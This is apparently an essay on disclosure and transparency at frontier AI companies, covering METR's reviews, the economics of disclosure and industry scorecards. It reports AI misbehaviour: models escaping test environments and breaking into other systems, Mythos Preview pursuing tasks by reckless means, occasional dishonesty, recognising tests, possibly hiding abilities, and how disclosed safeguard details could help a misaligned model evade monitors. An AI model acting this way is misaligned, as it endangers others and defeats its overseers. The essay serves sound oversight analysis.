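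The update still seems a reasonable response to surprising evidence, at least in direction. It led Lifland and colleagues to call for companies to pause or greatly slow frontier development, ideally followed by an international agreement. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other people revising their forecasts after METR's report, though many remained sceptical. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so people who changed their minds because of the report were trusting METR's judgement about records they could not read. METR itself said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

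### What a view from inside adds

METR could not have made its assessment from the company's papers alone. Papers usually present finished work and leave out most of the discussions and decisions that produced it, as well as unsuccessful work. To illustrate how far companies are from complete openness, Bostrom imagines a laboratory with cameras and microphones that are always on, so that outsiders can listen to research conversations and management meetings.

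Much of what they would hear concerns unwritten routines. A company's policy might require an expert to review every change to the code that trains its models. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what share of such changes a human expert reviews, and how. That would help, but the share could be 100% whether an expert carefully reads ten changes a day or approves two hundred without reading them, and someone who sits near the reviewers can tell which is happening.

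Abandoned projects are harder to see from outside because there may be no paper about them. If a team tries a new way of monitoring models and gives up, the reason matters. The method may not have worked, in which case other companies could avoid wasting time on it, or it may have worked but slowed the researchers down, which would reveal something about the company's priorities.

An inside observer can also learn who can stop a launch. A visitor could ask who had the authority to block wide internal use of Mythos Preview after its 24-hour alignment review, whether that person had ever used it, and what happened afterwards. An organisation chart shows only who has the authority, and is sometimes wrong about that.

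Outsiders can struggle to answer even simple questions about an AI company. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts how Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing information about its safety tests. During those weeks, outsiders could not tell whether Google had done any testing, though anyone on the testing team could have told them.

But an observer inside a company can still miss the truth. Anderljung and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, whose external auditors failed to uncover and report fraud, partly because they were not independent of its management. Interviews also have limits. Employees know their answers may affect their employer, and they may not know what other teams are doing.

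### One document and three readers

Suppose a company writes a detailed description of how it protects and monitors its internal models. The description covers who can use them, what the automated monitors look for, which actions need human approval, and where the safeguards failed in tests.

An auditor could compare this description with the company's policy, then check whether staff follow it. The section on failures would be especially useful because it shows whether the company looks for problems and fixes them. Charnock and colleagues give an example of what such access can achieve. David Rein of METR spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which the company could then address.

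A competitor would read the same pages for other reasons. It might copy the protections, which would be good for everyone. But to explain what the monitors watch, the company has to explain what its models do, so the description may reveal where the models work in the training process and how long they run unsupervised. The competitor could learn new uses for its own models or infer how far the company has automated its research. If the safeguards look weak, the competitor might also cite them to argue that its own are good enough.

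The section an auditor needs most is also the one most useful to a thief. A thief can use a description of an unrepaired weakness to decide where to try first, and a list of people with access to decide whom to target. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could use information about safeguards to evade them.

One proposal is to separate alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can usually describe the principles it trains a model to follow without exposing a weakness, but details of its monitors are riskier to disclose. Separating the two makes it easier to share the harmless part of a company's documentation, but an auditor who receives only that part cannot judge whether the monitors work.

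Theft and competition are real reasons for secrecy. Lifland and colleagues believe that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal its training method, and perhaps the weights themselves. A thief can gain a lot without the weights. Anderljung and colleagues point out that information about a model's size, training or abilities can make it easier to build a similar one. Anthropic gave competition as the reason for its redactions in METR's November assessment, where it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

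### How open should AI research be?

This debate began when the leading companies were much more open than they are now. In *Clopen AI* (August 2016), Krakovna asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and noted that many people were justifiably afraid of a few people controlling the most powerful systems. Bostrom argued that this question has no single answer, because a developer can be open about its code, data, scientific ideas, safety methods, capabilities or goals, and openness about each has different effects.

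Bostrom thought more openness would mostly do good in the short term. Many people can use the same software or idea at once, so sharing it spreads the benefits cheaply. The long-term effect on progress is less clear. A company that cannot profit from its discoveries may invest less in research, but researchers who share their work avoid duplicating each other's.

The strongest argument against openness in Bostrom's paper concerns a race to build very advanced AI. If everyone shares code and ideas, no developer can get far ahead. A developer with a long lead can spend six months on safety and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead may lose the race if it adopts any safety method that delays its system or makes it less capable. Openness could therefore make each competitor less careful, even if all of them would prefer to be careful.

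However, openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of AI for itself. Bostrom also favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. Whether faster progress is good may depend on whose interests count, since people alive today could gain from getting useful AI sooner, while future generations might prefer slower, safer progress.

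Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined the narrower question of whether publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. They wrote after a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would soon build their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students replicated the model and published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

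Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the comparison with computer security works. They assess the harm from a publication by asking whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether those attackers can use it. The people who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. They assess the benefit by asking whether defenders already had the knowledge, whether a good defence exists, and how much it costs to put in place.

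Software flaws do well on this test. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks and distribute it automatically, and attackers may well find the flaw anyway. Flaws in the master-key systems of office buildings do worse, because someone has to replace the locks by hand. Nuclear engineering does worse still, since a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits, which are also hard to change. Criminals once used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people cannot easily stop recognising colleagues by their voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

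Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers deciding whether to publish should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. They reject the common defence that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasoned this way, everything would be published.

Their test was meant for scientific research, but it also helps with the document about safeguards. A weakness in one company's monitoring resembles a software flaw, because a single organisation can repair it. After the repair, the details are much less useful to a thief, and the company can publish them. A training method is more like the centrifuge, because nobody can take the knowledge back once a rival or a foreign government has learned it. This difference supports keeping most weaknesses secret temporarily and some training methods secret for longer, but it does not support hiding whether the company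 has safeguards at all.

Shevlane and Dafoe also left out benefits unrelated to misuse, such as public control over science, and acknowledged that openness helps people hold laboratories accountable, so their conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's support for outside supervision. Companies now publish much less of their technical work than they did in 2017. The pressing question is how much they should reveal about their safety practices and plans, since the case for openness is strongest there.

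### Graded disclosure

A company can publish a summary, give more detail to vetted evaluators and reserve some information for governments. Charnock and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement for internal deployment, and say companies should update their reports at least every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

One proposal gives priority to four kinds of information that AI companies could report, on the grounds that they are very useful and not too costly or risky to disclose: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards it has, and how much humans review changes to the training process. For now, the proposal leaves companies to decide which details to publish and which to share privately. Companies can also delay publication. If naming a new model would alert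 rivals to a training run, the company can tell auditors and regulators first and the public a little later.

Vetted evaluators need enough detail to test a company's public statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices with company equipment, while keeping the right to redact certain sensitive findings. Evaluators who do not need to enter the building can work with a model through a controlled online connection, without receiving a copy that someone could steal. Anderljung and colleagues call this structured access.

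Governments may need information that even a trusted evaluator should not have, such as an unfixed weakness in a widely used encryption method. They can also require regular reports. New York's RAISE Act calls for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But the public learns from a confidential report only if someone in government acts on it or explains it. Charnock and colleagues concede that the recipient may not be able to verify what a company writes about its own systems.

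### Security as a pretext

Companies can also use security as an excuse to hide facts that would merely embarrass them. For about fifty years, tobacco companies concealed evidence that their products were harmful, and Anderljung and colleagues expect AI developers to face similar temptations. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that AI companies "do the homework and grade the homework". When a company removes text, readers cannot tell whether the text would have helped a thief or only damaged the company's reputation.

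Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why the suspicion is reasonable. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

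In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Readers did not learn how close that judgment was until November. It is hard to see how admitting the uncertainty in August would have helped a competitor much, or a thief at all. This does not prove that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Its public sentence matched its central estimate, and it gave METR the private version and allowed it to publish its disagreement.

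The best protection against a false excuse is an outsider who reads the full text and can say whether the company had a good reason for each omission. METR has done part of this job. It received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions in its review (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered a report that relied heavily on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic should have left that evidence out. In November METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. Such a disclosure helps readers judge how much the missing evidence matters, but not whether the company was justified in removing it.

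Such a reviewer also needs to be able to disagree with the company without losing access. Anderljung and colleagues warn that whoever decides on access effectively has a veto over the scrutiny. If the company decides, it can avoid an unwelcome judgement about its secrecy by not inviting the reviewer back.

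## What the companies know that outsiders do not

Even a reviewer who reads every redacted line may lack the most important information, because the company may never have written it down, may not be doing what it wrote, or may not know the answer either. Economists call it hidden information when one side knows a fact that the other needs, such as what a model can do, and hidden action when one side cannot see how the other behaves, such as whether a company applies a safeguard it promised. When the company has not detected a danger itself, the problem is shared ignorance.

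A company can solve the problem of hidden information by publishing what it knows. Solving hidden action requires someone who can inspect or watch the company. Even complete openness doesn't solve shared ignorance, because the company has nothing to disclose until someone investigates further.

### Hidden information and hidden action

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

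Anthropic's Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the company's past trend would have predicted, and Anthropic had to judge whether AI was already speeding up its research. It interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human work. In a passage quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but also the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion.

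*From Claude Mythos‘ system card* offers an example of hidden action. Readers there asked online whether Anthropic's February 2026 risk report should have covered Mythos Preview. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report to cover an internal model if the company determines that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The report apparently came out the same day that staff got Mythos Preview. The answer depends on what Anthropic's staff had determined by then and whether they had tried to determine anything, and outsiders could see neither. One reader acknowledged that the danger may not have been clear yet, and there is no public evidence of bad faith.

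When an employer cannot see how hard an agent works, a problem called hidden action, the standard commercial remedy is to tie pay to results. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes an employer who can pay more when profit is high, provided that high profit is evidence of effort. Results are weak evidence of how carefully a company handles safeguards, because careless companies also get through most quarters without a catastrophe. Outsiders therefore have to look at the safeguards themselves.

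### Six weeks with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and a small group had tested it even earlier. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues put the interval at "at least six weeks" and describe internal use for weeks or months as normal for frontier AI developers.

Those weeks were valuable to the company. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that staff using the model were on average four times as productive. But in the first weeks, some insiders claimed that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and these claims did not hold up when Anthropic looked more closely.

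They were also wrong about the model's dangers. In the 24-hour review before wide internal use, specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For example, they replayed a week of real requests from the company's coding work and checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities. They found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before lifting the block on wide internal use.

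The review missed the worst behaviour. During internal use, Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, in which the model typically used reckless means to pursue a task it had been given. Nearly all of them, including the most severe, involved early versions. The company later wrote that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed those versions internally. It changed the training several times in response and considers the final model much improved.

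Anthropic has explained why the review fell short. Its automated tests could not convincingly imitate very long working sessions, where the trouble arose. Restricting the model to a few testers made the review safer, but the testers tried fewer kinds of work as a result. They also had only a day, so they concentrated on blatant failures.

Rare behaviour is also hard to catch for statistical reasons. In later monitoring, Anthropic found clear dishonesty in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs, or one in 500,000. If the rate were exactly that and cases occurred independently, a tester who examined 10,000 outputs would have about a 2% chance of seeing at least one case. A 95% chance would require about 1.5 million outputs. A company whose staff use a model all day can collect that many outputs, but an outside evaluator with a few days of access usually can't.

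Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that this has become more common, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. Anthropic used interpretability methods to estimate that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. The company thought this low enough to trust its overall picture of the model. But it also reported finding oversights late in the process that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do, and it was not confident that it had found them all.

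Like everyone else, Anthropic did not know about the danger for part of those six weeks. It knew for the rest of that time, while the public still did not. Most outsiders learned about the early versions only after the company had replaced them. A quarterly report might not have helped, since all 42 days could fall between two reports.

### Four categories of information

Charnock and colleagues identify four categories of information that developers should disclose about internal deployment, and weigh the benefits of disclosing each against the risks.

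| Category | What outsiders would learn | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, how they score on AI research tasks, and what share of the company's computing they use | Outsiders can see how fast AI is advancing inside the company and which dangers may come next | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up |
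| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work people review | Outsiders can judge how much damage an internal accident could do | Competitors learn working methods, and the company may look careless |
| Safety mitigations | Which monitors and restrictions apply, and how the company has tried to defeat them | Experts can find weaknesses and judge whether the protections are adequate | Thieves or a misaligned model may learn how to evade them |
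| Governance | Which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how staff can report concerns | Outsiders can judge whether too few people control the models | The company may avoid examining itself, or cite a competitor's weaker rules to excuse its own |

The information on capabilities mostly addresses hidden information, and much of the rest addresses hidden action. Disclosing how a company divides its computing power, for example, is useful but could do harm. If a developer suddenly moves much of its computing from customers to its own models, outsiders learn that it may be automating its research, but competitors learn this too and may feel forced to follow. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public only a rough summary.

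Part of the risk in disclosing usage is embarrassment. A company that lets models work for days without supervision may not want anyone to know. Charnock and colleagues concede that a confidential report spares the company public criticism but that a regulator may still find the practice alarming. That seems a poor reason for secrecy, since a regulator's job is to find alarming practices.

Disclosing safety mitigations poses the more serious conflict, because details that inform auditors can also help thieves. But a company can reveal that it has tried to fool its own monitors without revealing what worked. Charnock and colleagues also want companies to report scores from misalignment tests, so that readers can judge whether the safeguards suit the model.

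The most awkward governance risk is that a company required to publish what it finds about its own failings has a reason not to look for them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that outside reviewers could agree to keep their findings confidential, which may make staff more candid. The public then has to trust the reviewers, but a candid private review is probably more useful than a published one in which nobody asked hard questions.

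Outsiders may be unable to verify the answers in any category, but Charnock and colleagues think that companies have little incentive to mislead, because regulators can hold a written statement against them if it later proves false. This argument is persuasive for facts that tend to come out, such as a model's existence, but much less so for details such as how carefully someone reviewed a change to the training code.

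### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have an argument that companies will disclose even unflattering facts without a law that makes them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) presents it with an example about apples.

A seller offers a closed box holding between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number, the buyer knows that the seller knows, and the seller may stay silent but may not lie. Suppose the seller labels the box "at least six apples". If there were seven, the seller could have written "at least seven" and charged more, so there must be exactly six. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would have said so. A silent seller therefore gets the lowest price, and every seller with any apples does better by giving the true number.

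This is often called unravelling. The sellers with the fullest boxes disclose what they have first, which lowers the average among those who stay silent. The sellers with the next fullest boxes then have the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the empty box. Grossman showed that the argument holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

Milgrom reached a similar result for what he called games of persuasion, in which an interested party chooses what evidence to show a decision-maker. His examples include a salesman facing a customer and a firm facing its regulator. The decision-maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", or assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The firm's best reply is to disclose everything.

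By the same argument, if an AI company has published the same five safety tests for every model and publishes only four for the next one, readers should suspect that the fifth went badly. Redactions allow a similar inference because they show that something is missing. Readers get no such sign when a company leaves a subject out entirely. For its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would ask all internal and external reviewers who saw the redacted text to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

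The argument depends on two conditions besides a ban on lying. First, Grossman assumed that people could easily check a statement afterwards, as they can count apples. A doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world is too vague to check, and so is a developer's statement that its model is "safe". Second, the sceptic must have some power over the company. A buyer can refuse to pay, but a model in internal use has no outside buyers, so public suspicion may have very little effect on the company.

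### Where the argument breaks down

Milgrom's result holds only if the informed side loses nothing by communicating and the decision-maker can tell when that side is withholding something. Often neither condition holds for frontier AI developers.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, even when releasing it would not reduce their firms' earnings. He argued that they can do so because investors do not know whether they have the information. Investors cannot tell a silent manager with bad news from one with no news, so a manager can withhold bad news without revealing that it exists.

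An invented example shows how much this lets companies hide. Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and each company wants outsiders to think its score is high. If everybody knows every company has run the test, unravelling leaves nobody silent except a company that scored 0. Now suppose only three in four companies have run it, and outsiders cannot tell which. Companies that scored below about 33 will then stay silent. A quarter of all companies are silent because they never ran the test, and their models would have scored 50 on average. Another quarter are silent because they scored below 33, with an average of about 17. Outsiders should therefore expect a silent company's score to be about 33, so a company that scored 20 gains by saying nothing.

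Silence is still a bad sign, since the average of 33 for silent companies is well below the overall average of 50, but outsiders can no longer use it to identify the worst cases. An easy partial remedy would be to require companies to state which tests they have run, even if they keep the results private. Outsiders would then know which silent companies were withholding results, provided the companies told the truth about their testing.

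Disclosure may also harm a company. In a model that the accounting scholar Verrecchia published in 1983, a manager always has the information but loses something by releasing it, for instance because competitors can use it. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises the result as a threshold, with the manager disclosing only news above a certain quality. In the invented example, suppose every company has run the test but publishing a score does as much harm as losing 10 points. Companies that scored below 20 will stay silent. Their average is 10, and a company with exactly 20 would be left with the equivalent of 10 after publishing, so it gains nothing by doing so. If publishing does this harm and outsiders are also unsure which companies have run the test, the threshold rises to about 44.

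Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) asked what protects a developer that reveals a danger before it has a fix. They warned that without protection from legal or reputational consequences, organisations may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

Other costs come from rivals, and these fall most heavily on the companies that outsiders most need to hear from. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has solid evidence of a dangerous capability. If it publishes a warning, defenders can prepare, but a competitor may infer that the laboratory has made progress and speed up its own research. In the model, the share of such laboratories that issue a warning is

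share that warn = (b − Kx) / C

Here b is the laboratory's benefit from warning and x is the chance that the competitor speeds up in response. K is the laboratory's loss if that happens, and C is the highest possible cost of preparing the warning. K is larger for a laboratory with a valuable lead. With invented values of b = 2.3, x = 0.5 and C = 10, and a K of 3 for advanced laboratories and 1 for the others, 8% of the advanced laboratories warn, compared with 18% of the others.

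In this model, paying laboratories to warn also increases the acceleration that warnings cause. As long as the competitor responds to only some warnings, doubling b doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one sets off a response, so warnings cause four times as much acceleration. Someone who examined only the published warnings would see nothing wrong, because they would all be true and the mix of laboratories issuing them would not change. Adding a confidential channel makes the competitor less likely to react to each public warning.

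In Ding's analysis, voluntary warnings make an accident less likely overall if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory will warn only when the help to defenders outweighs the danger from a faster competitor. A laboratory that also gets an outside reward may warn even when the danger is greater.

There is little evidence that competitors behave this way. OpenAI's chief executive called the Mythos Preview announcement "fear-based marketing", and the company soon expanded its own programme of restricted access to cybersecurity models, but Ding grants that public records cannot show that one caused the other. In a clearer case, from mathematics, OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI was responding to news of progress that came without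 a safety warning, but the case still makes the central assumption plausible. It also suggests that outsiders should not be reassured by how few warnings the leading companies issue.

### A silent quarter: an invented example

Even a perfectly sceptical reader can learn only what a company has found. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a sender who investigates in secret and has limited room to misreport the findings. In the model, a maximally sceptical receiver learns everything the sender discovered, but cannot learn what the sender did not discover.

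An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of a serious incident in any quarter. It detects 70% of incidents, discloses 60% of those, and never raises a false alarm. If the company reports nothing for a quarter, how likely is it that an incident occurred?

Imagine 1,000 such quarters. Incidents occur in 300 of them, and the company detects 210 and discloses 126. That leaves 174 quarters with an incident and no report, plus 700 quarters in which nothing happened. So 174 of the 874 silent quarters contain an incident, or about 20%. In general, if p is the prior chance of an incident, d the detection rate and r the disclosure rate,

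chance of an incident after silence = p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)]

The lack of reported incidents has lowered the chance that one has occurred from 30% to 20%, which is only slightly reassuring. The table divides that 20% between the chance that the company is hiding an incident and the chance that nobody has noticed one.

| Detection rate | Disclosure rate | Chance of an incident after silence | Company knows and is silent | Nobody knows |
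|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 19.9% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| 70% | 95% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 11.2% |
| 70% | 100% | 11.4% | 0% | 11.4% |
| 95% | 95% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

(Some rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

Raising the disclosure rate to 95% lowers the chance to about 13%. If the company disclosed everything it found, the chance would still be 11.4%, because outsiders would know only as much as the company's own staff, who should believe the same figure after finding nothing. Lowering it to about 4% requires the company to detect 95% of incidents and disclose 95% of those it detects.

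Detection also cannot replace honest disclosure. The formula depends only on the product of the two rates, so a company that detected every incident but still disclosed 60% of them would leave the chance at about 15%. Detection has a separate benefit, though, because a company can repair a problem even if it hides it, while a problem that nobody has noticed may continue.

Companies that find and disclose more of their incidents can also look worse. At the original rates, the company reports an incident in about 13% of quarters. With both rates at 95%, it reports one in about 27%, although the number of incidents is the same. Ranking companies by reported incidents therefore penalizes those that look hardest and disclose the most.

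That can undo the benefit of a disclosure rule. Suppose a new law raises the disclosure rate to 95%, but the company responds by monitoring less, and its detection rate drops from 70% to 40%. The chance that an incident occurred in a silent quarter is then 21%, slightly higher than before the law. If companies avoid self-scrutiny, as Charnock and colleagues warn, outsiders could be worse informed even if almost every incident known to the companies became public. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2009), a survey of persuasion games, covers the general problem that sellers may do too little testing and reporting, or too much, when both are costly.

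The calculation's accuracy depends on its inputs, and outsiders rarely know any of them. The detection rate is the hardest to determine because nobody can count the incidents that everyone missed. A company can estimate it by staging misbehaviour and measuring how often its monitors detect it, which is one reason to ask for the results of such tests. But the estimate covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that the company thought to stage, and Anthropic's 24-hour review included too few long working sessions.

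## What can be learned from documents and outside tests

An appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, how it tested its automated monitors, and what their limitations are. Anyone can read the public version or test a released model by sending it requests. Documents and outside tests are the easiest ways to study an AI company because neither requires working there.

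### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a company's standing policy on dangerous models. It defines the levels of capability that call for stronger protection and describes what the company will do when a model reaches them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed making such documents a legal requirement, partly because companies could otherwise withdraw their voluntary disclosures as models became more powerful. Some governments have since passed laws of this kind.

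A system card applies the framework to a particular model. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1, the level at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The company gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

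In its August risk report, Anthropic divides its case about misaligned models into eight claims. For example, it argues that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it already knows about is small.

Critics can challenge an argument in this form more easily than a reassuring summary, because they can see what each step rests on. For example, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It gives four arguments, based on its earlier models, its experience with adversarially designed training, the training of these models and its tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports at most "unlikely". Together they can support a stronger conclusion, but only if they would fail for different reasons.

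Suppose each of four checks would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But if one weakness, such as a model's ability to recognise tests, defeats all four at once, the chance is still 30%. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. How far the four arguments overlap is a matter of judgement, and the company made that judgement itself. It also had the assessment reviewed by Claude, but Claude is its own model and not an outside reviewer.

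### Who decides what to leave out

In his September essay, Dario Amodei noted that Anthropic's system cards and risk reports already ran to hundreds of pages, but admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball, who grades companies' documents every week, takes this to mean that a long document may still be incomplete (*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

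Some omissions have good reasons, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the two familiar ones, preventing misuse and protecting commercial secrets. But a company can also leave out a whole subject. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of the company's first risk report, found sections "conspicuously missing" from the report's 104 pages. It proposed that future reports list "Risks Not Considered" and explain why the company left out each one, often in just a sentence or two. The list would include any omitted risk that another major developer discusses in its own documents. This seems worth doing because readers can't see these omissions as they can see redactions.

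The company also picks the tests that the document reports. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare the models released in one busy week and found that each developer runs its own selection of tests. Even two companies' scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable, because one company may have used a different version of it or given its model better tools. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made a model better behaved or has only taught it to do well on the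 alignment tests.

Companies can also change the thresholds they use to judge models. The August risk report has sections on updated thresholds for two dangers, the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons for both changes, but a reader who learns that a model is still below a threshold needs to check whether that threshold has changed.

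Documents are most convincing when they contain something the company would rather not report, because it has little reason to invent such things. Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model, when tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. In the Mythos 5.1 card, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain. Old documents are also useful because anyone can compare a company's promises from one year to the next.

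### How scorecards grade the companies

Few people have time to read hundreds of pages from each company, so several groups publish grades. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven volunteer experts public material, such as policies, research papers and news articles, along with survey answers from companies that chose to respond. The experts awarded letter grades, which correspond to numbers from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F.

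| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information Sharing | Current Harms | Existential Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | D- | F |
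| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F | F |

The other three domains are risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. Every company did badly on existential safety, which covers whether a company could keep control of much more capable systems. Reviewers called the industry's attempts "entirely inadequate" and doubted that methods for detecting a misaligned model would be enough to stop it.

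Apart from ties, the companies rank in the same order for information sharing as they do overall. This is partly because information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators. Careful companies may also tend to be more open. But reviewers can only give credit for what they can see, so an F may mean either that a company does nothing about a risk or that it has published nothing about it. The grades for current harms are weak evidence that this limit affects the results, since there are only nine companies. That domain mostly concerns products already in use, which outsiders can examine for themselves, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better there than Meta, although Meta shares more information.

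The survey helps a little because companies can use it to describe practices they have never published. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part for the first time in the previous edition. Their answers are still self-reported.

The index covers companies' conduct as well as their paperwork. The reviewers also noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they came close to certain dangers, and had gradually reversed earlier bans on military use. The first finding came from comparing documents over time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took it as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. But an overall grade mixes evidence about conduct with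 evidence about policies and disclosure. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its readers, many of whom buy software, that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has the narrower purpose of measuring how open companies are. A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people can build many products on. The newest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). These cover what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after its release.

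The average score was 40 out of 100, a significant fall from the year before, according to Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time. Two of the newcomers, xAI and Midjourney, got 14 points each. Without those two, the average would be about 45:

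(13 × 40 − 2 × 14) / 11 ≈ 45

The low scores themselves are not in doubt. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, reports that xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about the data behind their models, the models' risks or any steps to reduce those risks.

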